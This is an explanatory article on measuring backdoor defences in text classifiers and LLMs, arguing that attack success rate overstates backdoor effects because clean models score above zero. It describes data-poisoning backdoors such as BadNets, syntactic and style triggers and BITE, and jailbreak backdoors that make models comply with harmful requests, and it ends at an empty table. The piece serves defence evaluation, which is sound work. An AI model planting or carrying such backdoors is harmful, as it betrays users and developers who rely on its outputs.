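# Attack success rate as a measure of backdoor defences, and why clean models can score high on it

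## Backdoors in text classifiers and the two standard scores

A text classifier gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Developers train classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, which they seldom write themselves. They download datasets, and often whole trained models, from public collections such as Hugging Face, which do little to check what people upload.

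A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants in a model by tampering with its training data or editing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model behaves normally on ordinary text, but gives the output the attacker wants when the text contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase, sentence structure or style the attacker chose beforehand. For a classifier, that output is usually one fixed label, called the target label. In an example from *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022), an attacker who has backdoored a phishing filter can get any email through it by rewriting the email to contain the trigger.

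Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, distinguish backdoors from ordinary data poisoning and adversarial examples. Ordinary data poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, so a developer who tests the model will probably notice. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters individually to fool a finished model, without interfering with its training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a kind of change to the input in advance, tampers with training so that the model responds to it, and later makes that kind of change to an input.

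### How poisoning implants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews as negative. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the meaningless token "mb" as the trigger and "negative" as the target label. The attacker takes a training set of film reviews, picks some positive ones such as "this movie is tasteful", inserts "mb" into each, changes their labels to negative, and leaves the other reviews unchanged. A developer then trains the classifier on the whole set in the usual way.

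Every training review that contains "mb", a token that hardly ever occurs in normal English, is labelled "negative". The model learns this association easily and loses no accuracy on other reviews, because they do not contain "mb". Once the classifier is in use, anyone who types "mb" into a glowing review can expect it to be classified as negative.

He and colleagues treat this as a case of spurious correlation, in which a model relies on a simple feature that happens to go with a label instead of learning the task. For example, models that judge how two sentences relate tend to answer "contradiction" when they meet words like "nobody" or "never", because those words appeared more often with that label in the training data. The model learned this association the same way it would learn "mb", although no attacker planted it.

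In the example above, the poisoned reviews carry wrong labels, which a person reading through the training set might notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that already have the target label and leaving all labels unchanged. With "negative" as the target, the attacker would add "mb" only to negative reviews. Relabelling the data would not help the developer, since the labels are already correct. However, the attack is weaker, because a negative review already contains many words that account for its label, so the model learns to rely less on the trigger. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) describe the same trade-off in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, and call the label-changing kind "dirty label".

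Defence papers mostly test dirty-label attacks, the kind that change labels. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences, most of them for image classifiers, and found that researchers had tested the vast majority only against dirty-label attacks. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026), a more recent defence paper, still uses this kind of attack, inserting triggers into 10 per cent of the examples outside the target class and relabelling them. Text papers commonly poison 20 per cent of the training set, far more than an attacker could count on inserting into most real datasets.

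### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a tester adds the trigger to test examples whose true label is not the target label, then calculates the share that the model assigns to the target label. The exact procedure varies between papers. Clean accuracy (CACC) is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, without triggers.

An attacker wants a high ASR, and also high clean accuracy, because nobody would keep a model that failed on normal text. Qi and colleagues therefore chose poisoning rates that made ASR as high as possible while keeping the loss of clean accuracy under 2 per cent. A successful backdoor may not lower clean accuracy at all. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT on film reviews poisoned with rare tokens. The resulting classifier gave the target label to 100 per cent of the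 triggered reviews, and its clean accuracy was 92.9 per cent, the same as a classifier trained on unpoisoned reviews.

A defence should therefore lower ASR, to reduce the harm from attacks, and leave CACC unchanged, so that the classifier remains useful. Lowering ASR is trivial if CACC can fall too. For example, a sentiment classifier that labelled every input "positive" would have an ASR of zero against an attacker aiming for "negative".

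Tong and colleagues got a similar result when they applied PURE, a defence that cuts parts out of the model, to a larger language model called RoBERTa-large. ASR fell to 0.0 per cent and clean accuracy to 50.9 per cent. A classifier that always answered "positive" would produce both scores. Its clean accuracy would be 50.9 per cent because 444 of the 872 reviews in the test set were positive.

### Five attacks

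*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tests its defence against the five most common attacks in this literature and shows what each one does to the same line from a film review: "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant."

BadNets, which began as an attack on image classifiers, inserts rare tokens at random positions, usually "cf", "tq", "mn", "bb" and "mb". In the sample line, "tq" appears after "affair". InsertSent (AddSent in some papers) inserts a fixed sentence instead. The sentence is "I watched this movie" for film reviews and "no cross, no crown" for other kinds of text.

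The Syntactic attack, also called HiddenKiller, uses a sentence structure as its trigger rather than fixed words. A paraphrasing model rewrites the input to fit one structure that is rare in the training data. Papers write this structure as S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase as subject, a verb phrase and a full stop. The sample line becomes "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant", which leaves out the first half of the original.

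LWS (learnable word substitution) comes from *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021). It swaps words for synonyms, and a trained component learns which combination of swaps triggers the backdoor. Some of the synonyms are poor. In the sample line, "hits" becomes "touches" and "it" becomes "sediment".

BITE spreads its trigger over many natural words. Yan and colleagues first find the word they can tie most tightly to the target label by adding it to training examples, using a language model to suggest places where it reads naturally. They make those edits and repeat the process with the next word until no useful word remains. Their list for film reviews starts with "just", "really", "and", "even" and "film". At test time, the attack goes down the list and adds whatever fits, so "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film". Yan and colleagues designed BITE as a clean-label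 attack that poisons only 1 per cent of the training data, but Arora and colleagues mainly report results for it at 20 per cent.

Arora and colleagues measured ASR on an undefended BERT classifier for film reviews. BadNets and InsertSent both reached 100 per cent, LWS 97.9 per cent, Syntactic 95.7 per cent and BITE 81.5 per cent.

### Five datasets

Nearly all of these experiments use the same few public datasets. The target labels below come from Arora and colleagues, except the one for MNLI, which comes from Tong and colleagues.

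| Dataset | Task | Classes | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 (positive, negative) | Negative |
| OLID | Offensive language in tweets | 2 (offensive, not offensive) | Not offensive |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Neutral |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 2 (entailment, not entailment) | Entailment |
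| AG News | Topic of news items | 4 (world, sports, business, science and technology) | Sports |

The target label is only a convention, and not all papers follow it. Qi and colleagues use "positive" for SST-2 and "world" for AG News, and Yan and colleagues also use "positive". Two papers can report an ASR for the same attack on the same dataset but count opposite mistakes. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the choice of label hardly affects attack results. That work concerns backdoored models, so it doesn't show that a model without a backdoor errs equally often in both directions.

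### What defences do

Some defences filter the training data before training the final model. He and colleagues' Z-Defense measures how strongly each word or grammatical pattern is associated with one label, then deletes every training example that contains an extreme case. It detects inserted triggers very well but also discards clean data. On SST-2, the version that uses only words removed every example poisoned by InsertSent, along with 24.6 per cent of the clean ones.

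ABL (anti-backdoor learning) also starts from the training data. It isolates examples that look poisoned, but keeps them and runs training in reverse on them so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label. Arora and colleagues class it as a training-stage defence, while Tong and colleagues list it among methods that purify a model.

A second group of defences leaves the model unchanged and acts on its inputs. ONION deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to the language model GPT-2. This works far better against a stray trigger word such as "tq" than against a fluent paraphrase. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAN, which compares the model's internal representation of an input, layer by layer, with those of known clean examples. It flags and rejects any input that lies too far from them.

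DAN rejects inputs that lie beyond a threshold distance, and accounts differ on how that threshold is set. Chen and colleagues set it so that DAN wrongly rejects about 5 per cent of clean validation inputs. Arora and colleagues object that the method requires knowing in advance exactly how many inputs carry a trigger. That knowledge may partly explain the very low ASR figures for DAN in their comparison.

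The remaining defences repair a model after training. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60 per cent of the defences they reviewed apply at this stage.

Attention heads are the components that weigh the words of an input against each other. PURE removes the heads whose behaviour differs between clean and poisoned text, then trains the remaining model further on clean data.

Arora and colleagues' method, WAG (weight averaging), averages the weights of the backdoored model with those of other models of the same architecture. The idea is that any one backdoor will then be in the minority. The other models may also have backdoors, provided the triggers differ. The results depend heavily on how many models are averaged. Against BadNets on SST-2, Arora and colleagues merged six BERT models, one of them clean, and got an ASR of 12.7 per cent. Tong and colleagues merged the backdoored model with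 just one other and got 74.3 per cent.

Tong and colleagues propose guided module substitution (GMS), which needs only one other model, trained on a similar task. GMS first replaces all the main modules of the backdoored model with their counterparts from the other model. It then restores the original modules step by step, each time making the change that best balances removing the backdoor against keeping accuracy.

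Researchers compete to report the lowest ASR with these methods, yet a clean model, one trained in the same way on unpoisoned data, can score far above zero. Arora and colleagues gave such a model the OLID tweets that the Syntactic attack had rewritten, and it assigned the target label to 58.3 per cent of them. If a defended model scores 60 per cent on those tweets, the score alone doesn't show whether the defence removed all of the backdoor or only part of it.

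## How attack success rate is computed

The attack success rate is a fraction:

ASR = (triggered source examples assigned to the target label) / (all triggered source examples)

The source examples are the test examples whose true label differs from the target label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) defines the rate this way for text classifiers, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) does the same for image classifiers. The formula doesn't depend on how a model came to behave as it does, so a tester can apply it to both clean and backdoored models.

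For example, a test set might contain 20 film reviews, ten positive and ten negative, with "negative" as the target label. The tester inserts the trigger into the ten positive reviews and runs a defended model on them. The model labels two of them negative, so its ASR is 2/10, or 20 per cent.

Suppose also that the model had already labelled one of those two reviews negative before the tester inserted the trigger, and that it labels all ten negative reviews correctly with or without the trigger. Other counting rules then give very different scores for the same model.

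| Examples counted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All source examples | 2/10 | 20% |
| Source examples the model got right without the trigger | 1/9 | 11% |
| All 20 reviews, with the trigger in each | 12/20 | 60% |

### Examples that already have the target label

A classifier that makes no mistakes and ignores the trigger should have an ASR of zero. If the tester also inserts the trigger into examples that already have the target label, this classifier labels them correctly, and each correct label counts as a successful attack. Its ASR then equals the share of the test set that has the target label, which is 50 per cent with two balanced classes and 10 per cent with ten.

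If a share p of the examples has the target label and the model classifies all of those correctly, the reported score is p + (1 − p) × ASR. On a balanced two-class task, a defence that cut the ASR from 100 to 20 per cent would appear to cut it only to 60 per cent.

Readers can often tell which rule a paper used from the sizes of its test sets. Tong and colleagues list 444 triggered reviews for SST-2, which is the number of positive reviews in the test set. For AG News they list 7,600 ordinary test items and 5,700 triggered ones, so they left out one of the four equally sized classes.

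*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on large language models, appears to leave the target-label examples in. Its formula divides by the whole triggered test set, which has 400 examples for SST-2, 800 for AG News and 1,400 for DBpedia, a 14-class topic task. The benchmark also measures how models respond to false triggers, using sets of 200, 600 and 1,300 examples, each smaller by exactly the number of examples in one class.

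On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BadNets had an attack success rate (ASR) of 51.5 per cent on SST-2, 27.4 per cent on AG News and 7.9 per cent on DBpedia. These scores are consistent with an ASR that counts test examples whose true label is already the target. With those examples included, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 50, 25 and 7.1 per cent. If the model labelled all of them correctly, its ASR on the remaining examples was about 3.0, 3.2 and 0.8 per cent, so the attack probably failed on SST-2 despite scoring above 50 per cent.

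*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark for large language models, reports similar figures for sentiment classification. Four unpoisoned models scored between 51 and 57 per cent with a trigger, and between 52 and 59 per cent without one. Competent models do not misread half of all film reviews, so most of these "successes" are probably correct answers. For models backdoored through direct edits to their weights, Li and colleagues take the high scores without a trigger as a sign of "residual vulnerability", but ordinary accuracy would explain much of that result.

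Sometimes readers can tell from a paper's results that target-class inputs were excluded, even when the paper doesn't say so. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, and mentions no exclusion. However, on Qwen2.5-7B its defence brings average ASR against dirty-label attacks below 7 per cent, while largely preserving performance on ordinary inputs. A working classifier could not score that low on SST-2 or AG News if the triggered set included the target class, because its correct answers on those inputs would count as successful attacks.

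### Examples the model already gets wrong

Even when the test set contains only source examples, the model will give some of them the target label without any trigger. The standard formula counts these as successes. The alternative is to count only the source examples that the model labels correctly without the trigger.

Let e be the share of source examples that the model mislabels without the trigger, and F the share of the remaining source examples that switch to the target label when the tester adds it. If the examples that were already wrong stay wrong, then ASR = e + (1 − e) × F. A model that mislabels 8 per cent of source examples and ignores the trigger has an ASR of 8 per cent, although F is zero. A backdoored model with the same error rate and an F of 99 per cent has an ASR of 99.1 per cent. Counting the examples that were already wrong therefore hardly changes the ASR in papers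 about attacks, but those examples can account for most of it in papers about defences.

If a tester leaves out the examples that a model misclassifies without the trigger, each model has its own test set. A defence that lowers clean accuracy leaves fewer examples to count, and they are probably the easier ones. The tester can avoid this by using one fixed set of examples for all the models.

Some papers, including the one that introduced PURE, report a label flip rate (LFR) instead of an ASR. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) equates the two. Tong and colleagues insert the trigger into each test example, change its label to the target label, and measure accuracy. On source examples, this accuracy equals the ASR, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the target label.

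The name "label flip rate" can also suggest a narrower or broader measure than ASR. Taken literally, a label flips only if the model gave a different one before, which would exclude inputs that the model already misclassified as the target without the trigger. In a task with more than two classes, a label can also flip to one that the attacker did not want. If the target is "sports" and the trigger makes a model move a world news item to "business", the label has flipped but the attack has failed. A flip rate may therefore not be comparable with an ASR from another paper unless their definitions match.

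### Which trigger, label and training run

A paper that tests several triggers can report the average success rate or the highest. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest. Its attack puts a backdoor into a general-purpose language model before anyone adapts the model to a task. Each of six rare tokens makes the model produce a fixed internal representation, and the label that results depends on the random seed (the number that sets the random choices) in later training.

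Zhang and colleagues trained each model with five seeds. They found each trigger's target label by giving the model the trigger alone, then took the highest ASR for each label across the seeds. For BERT on SST-2, this gave 100 per cent for "positive" and 93.0 per cent for "negative". These figures don't show that one of the six triggers did noticeably worse than the others on average. Taking the highest result also tends to overstate the typical ASR, because if five runs differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean.

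Whether the best or the average result is more relevant depends on what the attacker can find out. Riaz and Yu consider a supplier who keeps a copy of the backdoored model, tries many triggered inputs on it, and submits only one that works. The best result matters for that attacker, and even a low average ASR is dangerous. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' experiments never sees the final model and can't test triggers on it to choose the best one, so an average describes the threat better.

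Attacks that search for a trigger add another source of variation in ASR. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), different random seeds lead to different trigger words, and ASR on SST-2 varies with the word. Reporting only the best word from several searches therefore overstates what one search achieves.

The target label also affects ASR, especially for a model without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues don't report ASR for their clean models, but they test Softmax Attack, which searches for tokens that make an unmodified model misclassify text. On OLID, it made the same BERT model label 30.4 per cent of toxic tweets as non-toxic but only 8.5 per cent of non-toxic tweets as toxic. An arbitrary trigger might have less effect than tokens found by a search.

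### Inputs that a filter rejects

A defence such as DAN can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose it rejects 90 of 100 triggered source examples, and the model gives the target label to nine of the remaining ten. The ASR is 9 per cent if rejections count as failed attacks, but 90 per cent if the tester scores only the inputs that were not rejected.

The lower figure is the attacker's chance of success against the whole system. The higher one describes the model behind the filter, which still has its backdoor and would respond to the trigger without the filter. The lower figure is usually more useful for comparing a filter with a defence that repairs the model, provided that rejected clean inputs count as errors in clean accuracy. Otherwise, a filter that rejected nearly everything could score very well on both attack success rate and clean accuracy.

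Counting rejections as failures also lowers the score of a clean model, which affects how DAN's results should be read. The clean model described earlier gave the target label to 58.3 per cent of the OLID tweets that the Syntactic attack had rewritten. A filter that rejected 95 per cent of those tweets at random would reduce this to about 3 per cent, even though the model has no backdoor.

### Sampling error

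An ASR is an estimate from a limited number of examples. For a rate p measured on n examples, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate. The table shows this interval for a high and a low score on the triggered test sets that Tong and colleagues use.

| Dataset | Triggered examples | Margin at an ASR of 29% | Margin at an ASR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
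| SST-2 | 444 | ±4.2 points | ±2.0 points |
| OLID | 240 | ±5.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| MNLI | 285 | ±5.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| AG News | 5,700 | ±1.2 points | ±0.6 points |

A score of 29 per cent on OLID is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 35 per cent. The same score on AG News would be precise to about one percentage point. Papers commonly print these scores to one decimal place, although one OLID tweet changes the score by 0.4 points.

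A small difference in ASR between models can come from very few examples. After Tong and colleagues applied their defence, GMS, to a RoBERTa-large model backdoored with BadNets on SST-2, its ASR was 4.5 per cent. A clean model scored 4.1 per cent, a difference of about two reviews out of 444. Both models classify the same reviews, so the best way to compare them is to examine the individual reviews they classify differently, which the two percentages don't identify.

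Tong and colleagues average their main results over three training runs. This reduces the variation that comes from training, but all three runs use the same test examples, so more runs won't correct for examples that are unusually easy or hard.

The formula for the margin is unreliable near zero, and at zero it gives an interval of no width. As a rough substitute, if none of n attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tests backdoors in a model that writes peer reviews, using 100 triggered papers. Retraining on clean data reduced ASR from as much as 56 per cent to zero, which *AutoBackdoor* describes as completely eliminating the backdoor. With no successes in 100 papers, a true rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be plausible.

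### Models that generate text

A model that writes free text can give the attacker's answer in many wordings, so a tester needs a rule for recognising success. The simplest rule is string matching, which checks the output for a fixed piece of text. It works well when the attacker wants exact words. For example, one attack in Liu and colleagues' benchmark makes a model write code containing a line that prints "pwned!".

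Jailbreaking backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Testers often search replies for refusal phrases such as "I can't" and count any reply without one as a success. They therefore count a rambling, useless reply as a success, and miss a reply that contains an apology followed by the harmful instructions.

A third option is to have another language model judge each reply. Liu and colleagues tell their judge to answer "yes" if the reply contains detailed harmful content, even with a short disclaimer, and "no" if it refuses, changes the subject, or only promises to help. These rules deal with the obvious failures of keyword matching, but the score also depends on the judge's accuracy.

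Even classification is harder to score when a generative model does it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, with poisoned examples in the prompt, Falcon-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 0.25 per cent on SST-2. Its clean accuracy was 0.5 per cent, whereas random guessing would give about 50 per cent. The model was probably producing replies that matched neither label, so its low ASR is not evidence that it resisted the attack.

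A tester must also decide which part of the attack counts as success. The BadChain attack puts worked examples in the prompt to teach a model to add a false step to its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B included the false step in 82.5 per cent of its replies but reached the attacker's exact answer in only 8.6 per cent. For the much more capable Llama-3-70B, the figures were 99.2 and 84.4 per cent.

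Many target behaviours also occur without a trigger. Li and colleagues measured this by running unpoisoned and backdoored models on the same tasks, with and without triggers. The table gives their jailbreaking results, with the figures for backdoored models averaged over five data-poisoning attacks.

| Model | Unpoisoned, no trigger | Unpoisoned, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
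|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 26.3% | 34.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 83.2% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

The backdoored Mistral model complied with 88.9 per cent of triggered harmful requests, but the unpoisoned model complied with 83.2 per cent of them. Comparing the backdoored model with and without the trigger suggests that the trigger adds 31 percentage points. Comparing the two models on triggered requests gives a difference of only 6 points. The results differ because the poisoned training also made Mistral refuse more often when there was no trigger.

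The small differences between the two unpoisoned columns probably mean little. For the two Llama-2 models, most of the scores after poisoning are multiples of 1/99, which suggests a test set of about 99 requests. If the unpoisoned versions were tested on the same number, each score for Llama-2-7B-Chat has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, which is larger than the apparent effect of the trigger.

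Other behaviours have much lower starting rates. In the targeted refusal task, the attacker wants the model to refuse a harmless request with a set phrase such as "I am sorry". Unpoisoned models did this for at most 1.3 per cent of triggered requests, so nearly all of a high ASR on this task comes from the backdoor. The starting rate for biased text, by contrast, can be very high. Li and colleagues also tested an attack that alters a model's internal activations while it runs. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave biased completions 95.5 per cent of the time without the attack and 99.7 per cent of the time with it.

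Liu and colleagues report no ASR for unpoisoned models. Their nearest equivalent for harmful requests is a refusal rate, presumably measured on requests without the trigger. They describe it as the rate on poisoned inputs, but for one attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat they report a refusal rate of 97.5 per cent and an ASR of 87.0 per cent, which can't both be rates on the same inputs. If the refusal rate does cover untriggered requests, most attacks left the models' ordinary refusals largely intact, but an attack called VPI left Llama-3-8B refusing only 48 per cent of them.

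The false trigger rate shows whether a model responds only to the trigger or also to anything similar. On a hate speech task, an attack called CBA made Llama-2-7B-Chat give the target label to 100 per cent of tweets with the real trigger and 99 per cent of those with a false one. For BadNets, the figures were 99 and 10.5 per cent, so attack success rate alone would not distinguish the two attacks.

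The measured effect of a defence also depends on the starting ASR. Li and colleagues' table of defences for Llama-2-7B-Chat gives an average undefended jailbreaking ASR of 96.1 per cent, but the five scores behind that average are identical to those reported elsewhere for sentiment classification and seem to have been copied from the wrong column. The jailbreaking results in the table above average 84.2 per cent. Five of the six defences left ASR between 83 and 86 per cent, which is at least 10 points below the first average but almost the same as the second.

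## Why a clean model scores above zero

The clean-model ASR is the attack success rate of a clean model, measured on the same triggered test set as the backdoored or defended model. A clean model has no backdoor, so its "successes" must come either from mistakes it would make without the trigger or from the trigger's changes to the text.

Let e again stand for the untriggered error rate, the share of source examples that the model assigns to the target label without any trigger. Adding the trigger moves a further share g of the source examples to the target label, and may move a share r away from it. Then:

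clean-model ASR = e + (g − r)

The part in brackets is the trigger's own effect on a clean model. For example, suppose a clean model mislabels 8 of 100 positive reviews as negative. Adding the trigger makes it mislabel 5 more but correctly label 2 of the original 8. The ASR is then 11 per cent, with 8 points from ordinary error and 3 from the trigger. If the trigger corrected more labels than it made wrong, its effect would be below zero.

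Defence papers usually report a clean model's overall accuracy but not e, so readers have to estimate e to separate the two parts.

### From accuracy to attack success rate

*WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) derives the clean-model ASR from accuracy for tasks with two classes. Its defence trains a classifier on the suspect texts without their labels, guided only by a few seed words for each class. It then treats a training example as unreliable if its label differs from the classifier's prediction. How well this works depends on the clean-model ASR, which is how often a model without a backdoor predicts the poisoned label by mistake.

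The derivation goes as follows:

1. Assume the trigger is inert, meaning that a clean model gives every text the same label with the trigger as without it. The clean-model ASR then equals e.
2. With only two classes, a source example that doesn't get its true label must get the target label. So e equals 1 minus the accuracy on source examples.
3. Assume the model is not biased towards either label. Its accuracy on source examples is then the same as its accuracy on the whole test set, so the clean-model ASR equals 1 − accuracy.

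Jin and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that a trigger should have nothing to do with the task. In sentiment analysis, this allows "truck" or "phone" as a trigger but rules out "happy" or "poor". On the other assumption, they acknowledge in a footnote that the source examples are not a random sample, because the attacker leaves out the target class.

The formula matches a result from Tong and colleagues for a clean RoBERTa-large model on SST-2. The model's accuracy is 95.9 per cent, so the formula predicts an ASR of 4.1 per cent, and the ASR measured with the BadNets trigger is also 4.1 per cent. That is about 36 mistakes among all 872 reviews, of which 18 are among the 444 positive ones. The model errs about equally often on positive and negative reviews, as the formula requires.

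An exact match is partly luck. For a clean BERT-base model on the same dataset, the formula predicts 7.1 per cent and the measured rate is 8.5. For three larger models, the predicted and measured rates are 3.3 and 3.6 per cent (Llama-2), 2.9 and 3.8 (Mistral), and 3.0 and 5.0 (Qwen-2.5). All four predictions are within about two percentage points of the measured rate.

A clean model's error rate predicts its ASR poorly on OLID, the dataset of offensive tweets. The clean RoBERTa-large model has an accuracy of 84.9 per cent there, which predicts an ASR of 15.1 per cent, but the measured rate with BadNets is 29.0 per cent.

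### The miss rate on source examples

The source examples in OLID are its offensive tweets, which make up only 240 of the 860 in the test set. If the BadNets trigger is inert, the counts can be worked out from the two published percentages:

| Tweets | Number | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (source examples) | 240 | about 70 | 29% |
| Not offensive | 620 | about 60 | 10% |
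| All | 860 | about 130 | 15% |

The model misses offensive tweets three times as often as it wrongly flags harmless ones. Overall accuracy hides this because most of the test set is harmless tweets. The imbalance doesn't depend much on assuming that the trigger has no effect. If the rare tokens had pushed ten offensive tweets to "not offensive", the model would still miss 25 per cent of offensive tweets without the trigger and wrongly flag 11 per cent of harmless ones.

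So the quantity that matters is the miss rate on source examples, not the error rate on the whole test set. If π is the share of source examples in the test set and e′ is the error rate on the rest, then:

1 − accuracy = πe + (1 − π)e′

This also means that accuracy gives only limited information about e. Since e′ can't be negative, e can be at most (1 − accuracy)/π. On SST-2, where about half the reviews are source examples, an accuracy of 95.9 per cent means e is at most about 8 per cent. On OLID, an accuracy of 84.9 per cent is compatible with any value of e from zero to 54 per cent.

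If the attacker had wanted harmless tweets to be flagged as offensive, the same model would have had an ASR of about 10 per cent instead of 29.

The difference would also affect a filter like WeDef's. Suppose 5 per cent of a training set is poisoned and the filtering classifier is 84.9 per cent accurate. The formula gives a poisoned share of 0.9 per cent among the examples that pass the filter. That share would be about 1.8 per cent if the classifier missed 29 per cent of source examples. Jin and colleagues tested their method on film reviews and AG News, where the classes are roughly equal in size, so this problem would hardly have shown up.

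With more than two classes, an error counts towards ASR only if the model predicts the target label. On AG News, the clean RoBERTa-large model gets 4.6 per cent of items wrong, but with BadNets it assigns only 1.9 per cent of source examples to "sports". On MNLI, which has three classes, the error rate is 12.4 per cent, so the BadNets rate would be about 6 per cent if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels. The actual rate is 12.3 per cent. The model seems to label most of the sentence pairs it gets wrong as "neutral", which makes sense because neutral lies between entailment and contradiction.

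### Triggers that are not inert

The table gives Tong and colleagues' results for clean RoBERTa-large models with four triggers, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Error rate, no trigger (all classes) | BadNets | InsertSent | LWS | HiddenKiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| OLID | 15.1% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| MNLI | 12.4% | 12.3% | 12.6% | 26.4% | 36.9% |
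| AG News | 4.6% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Each row uses the same clean models and source examples, so the untriggered error rate e is the same within a row. Any difference between two triggers in a row must therefore come from the triggers, even though nobody has reported e.

A clean model's attack success rate is about 25 points higher with HiddenKiller than with BadNets on both OLID and MNLI. On OLID, the model misses about 129 of the 240 offensive tweets when HiddenKiller rewrites them, compared with about 70 with BadNets. Arora and colleagues trained their own clean BERT models and found the same order on OLID: 33.3 per cent for BadNets, 39.3 for InsertSent, 50.3 for LWS and 58.3 for HiddenKiller's syntactic trigger.

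InsertSent on SST-2 shows that a trigger can lower a clean model's ASR. The sentence "I watched this movie" gives a lower ASR than the rare tokens used by BadNets, and on RoBERTa-large this ASR is also below the overall error rate. The gap between the two attacks is larger on BERT-base, where ASR is 3.5 per cent for InsertSent and 8.5 per cent for BadNets, a difference of about 22 reviews out of 444. The added sentence probably makes some positive reviews look less negative to the model, although the rare tokens may also cause a few errors.

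A fifth attack, BITE, raises the clean-model ASR in another way, by adding words that already predict the target label.

### What rewriting does to a text

Descriptions of HiddenKiller usually assume that it preserves the text's meaning, including those in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026). If it always did, and if clean models relied only on meaning, the HiddenKiller column would look much like the BadNets column.

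A related attack uses a writing style as its trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrite texts with a model called STRAP, which paraphrases a sentence into plain wording and then into a chosen style, such as that of the Bible, Shakespeare or song lyrics. They too say the rewritten texts preserve meaning well. But either kind of rewriting can raise a clean model's ASR in several ways.

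**It can remove the evidence for the true label.** In one example from *Mind the Style of Text!*, a review calls a film "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth", and the Bible-style version calls it "a mighty work of the lord". A person can tell that the reviewer still approves, but the new version drops "stunning" and "lyrical", and a classifier trained on film reviews has probably learned much more about those words than about "mighty". Similarly, Tong and colleagues note that HiddenKiller's formal sentence templates drastically change the style of OLID's tweets, and much of what makes a tweet offensive is in its style.

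Lost evidence raises the ASR only if the model then defaults to the target label. This would explain much of the pattern in the table. "Not offensive" is the natural answer when a model finds nothing offensive, as is "neutral" when it finds neither a contradiction nor an entailment. But a model needs some sign of sport to choose "sports". It is more likely to label a garbled business story "world" or "science and technology", and that mistake doesn't count towards the ASR.

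QNLI fits this explanation too. Its target label is "entailment", meaning that the sentence answers the question. Arora and colleagues' clean BERT model gave that label to 11.3 per cent of source examples with BadNets, but to only 4.9 per cent with the syntactic trigger. Rewriting probably makes the sentence look less like the question, so the model predicts "entailment" less often.

A paraphrase used as a backdoor trigger can change the true label of a text. For example, a bad paraphrase may turn a positive review into a negative one. If the target label is negative, a clean model that classifies the new text correctly will give the target label, and the tester will count this as a successful attack. Even a perfect classifier would have an attack success rate above zero on such a test set.

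Qi and colleagues collected some evidence on how often paraphrasing changes a text's sentiment, although they were studying ordinary adversarial attacks on clean models. They tried up to 50 rewrites of each text until one fooled the model, then asked annotators whether the sentiment was still the same in 200 successful rewrites from each method. By majority vote, it was the same in only 49.5 per cent of the style rewrites and 43 per cent of those from SCPN, the paraphrasing model that HiddenKiller uses.

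The attack behind these figures keeps trying paraphrases until the model gives a different label. It therefore tends to select bad ones, so the figures don't mean that half of all rewrites change the sentiment. A backdoor attack rewrites each text only once, with a fixed trigger, but looking only at the rewrites that a clean model gets "wrong" must also select bad paraphrases to some degree.

If changed labels are a large part of the problem, better models should not help much. Tong and colleagues' results on SST-2 are consistent with this:

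| Clean model | Accuracy | BadNets ASR | HiddenKiller ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
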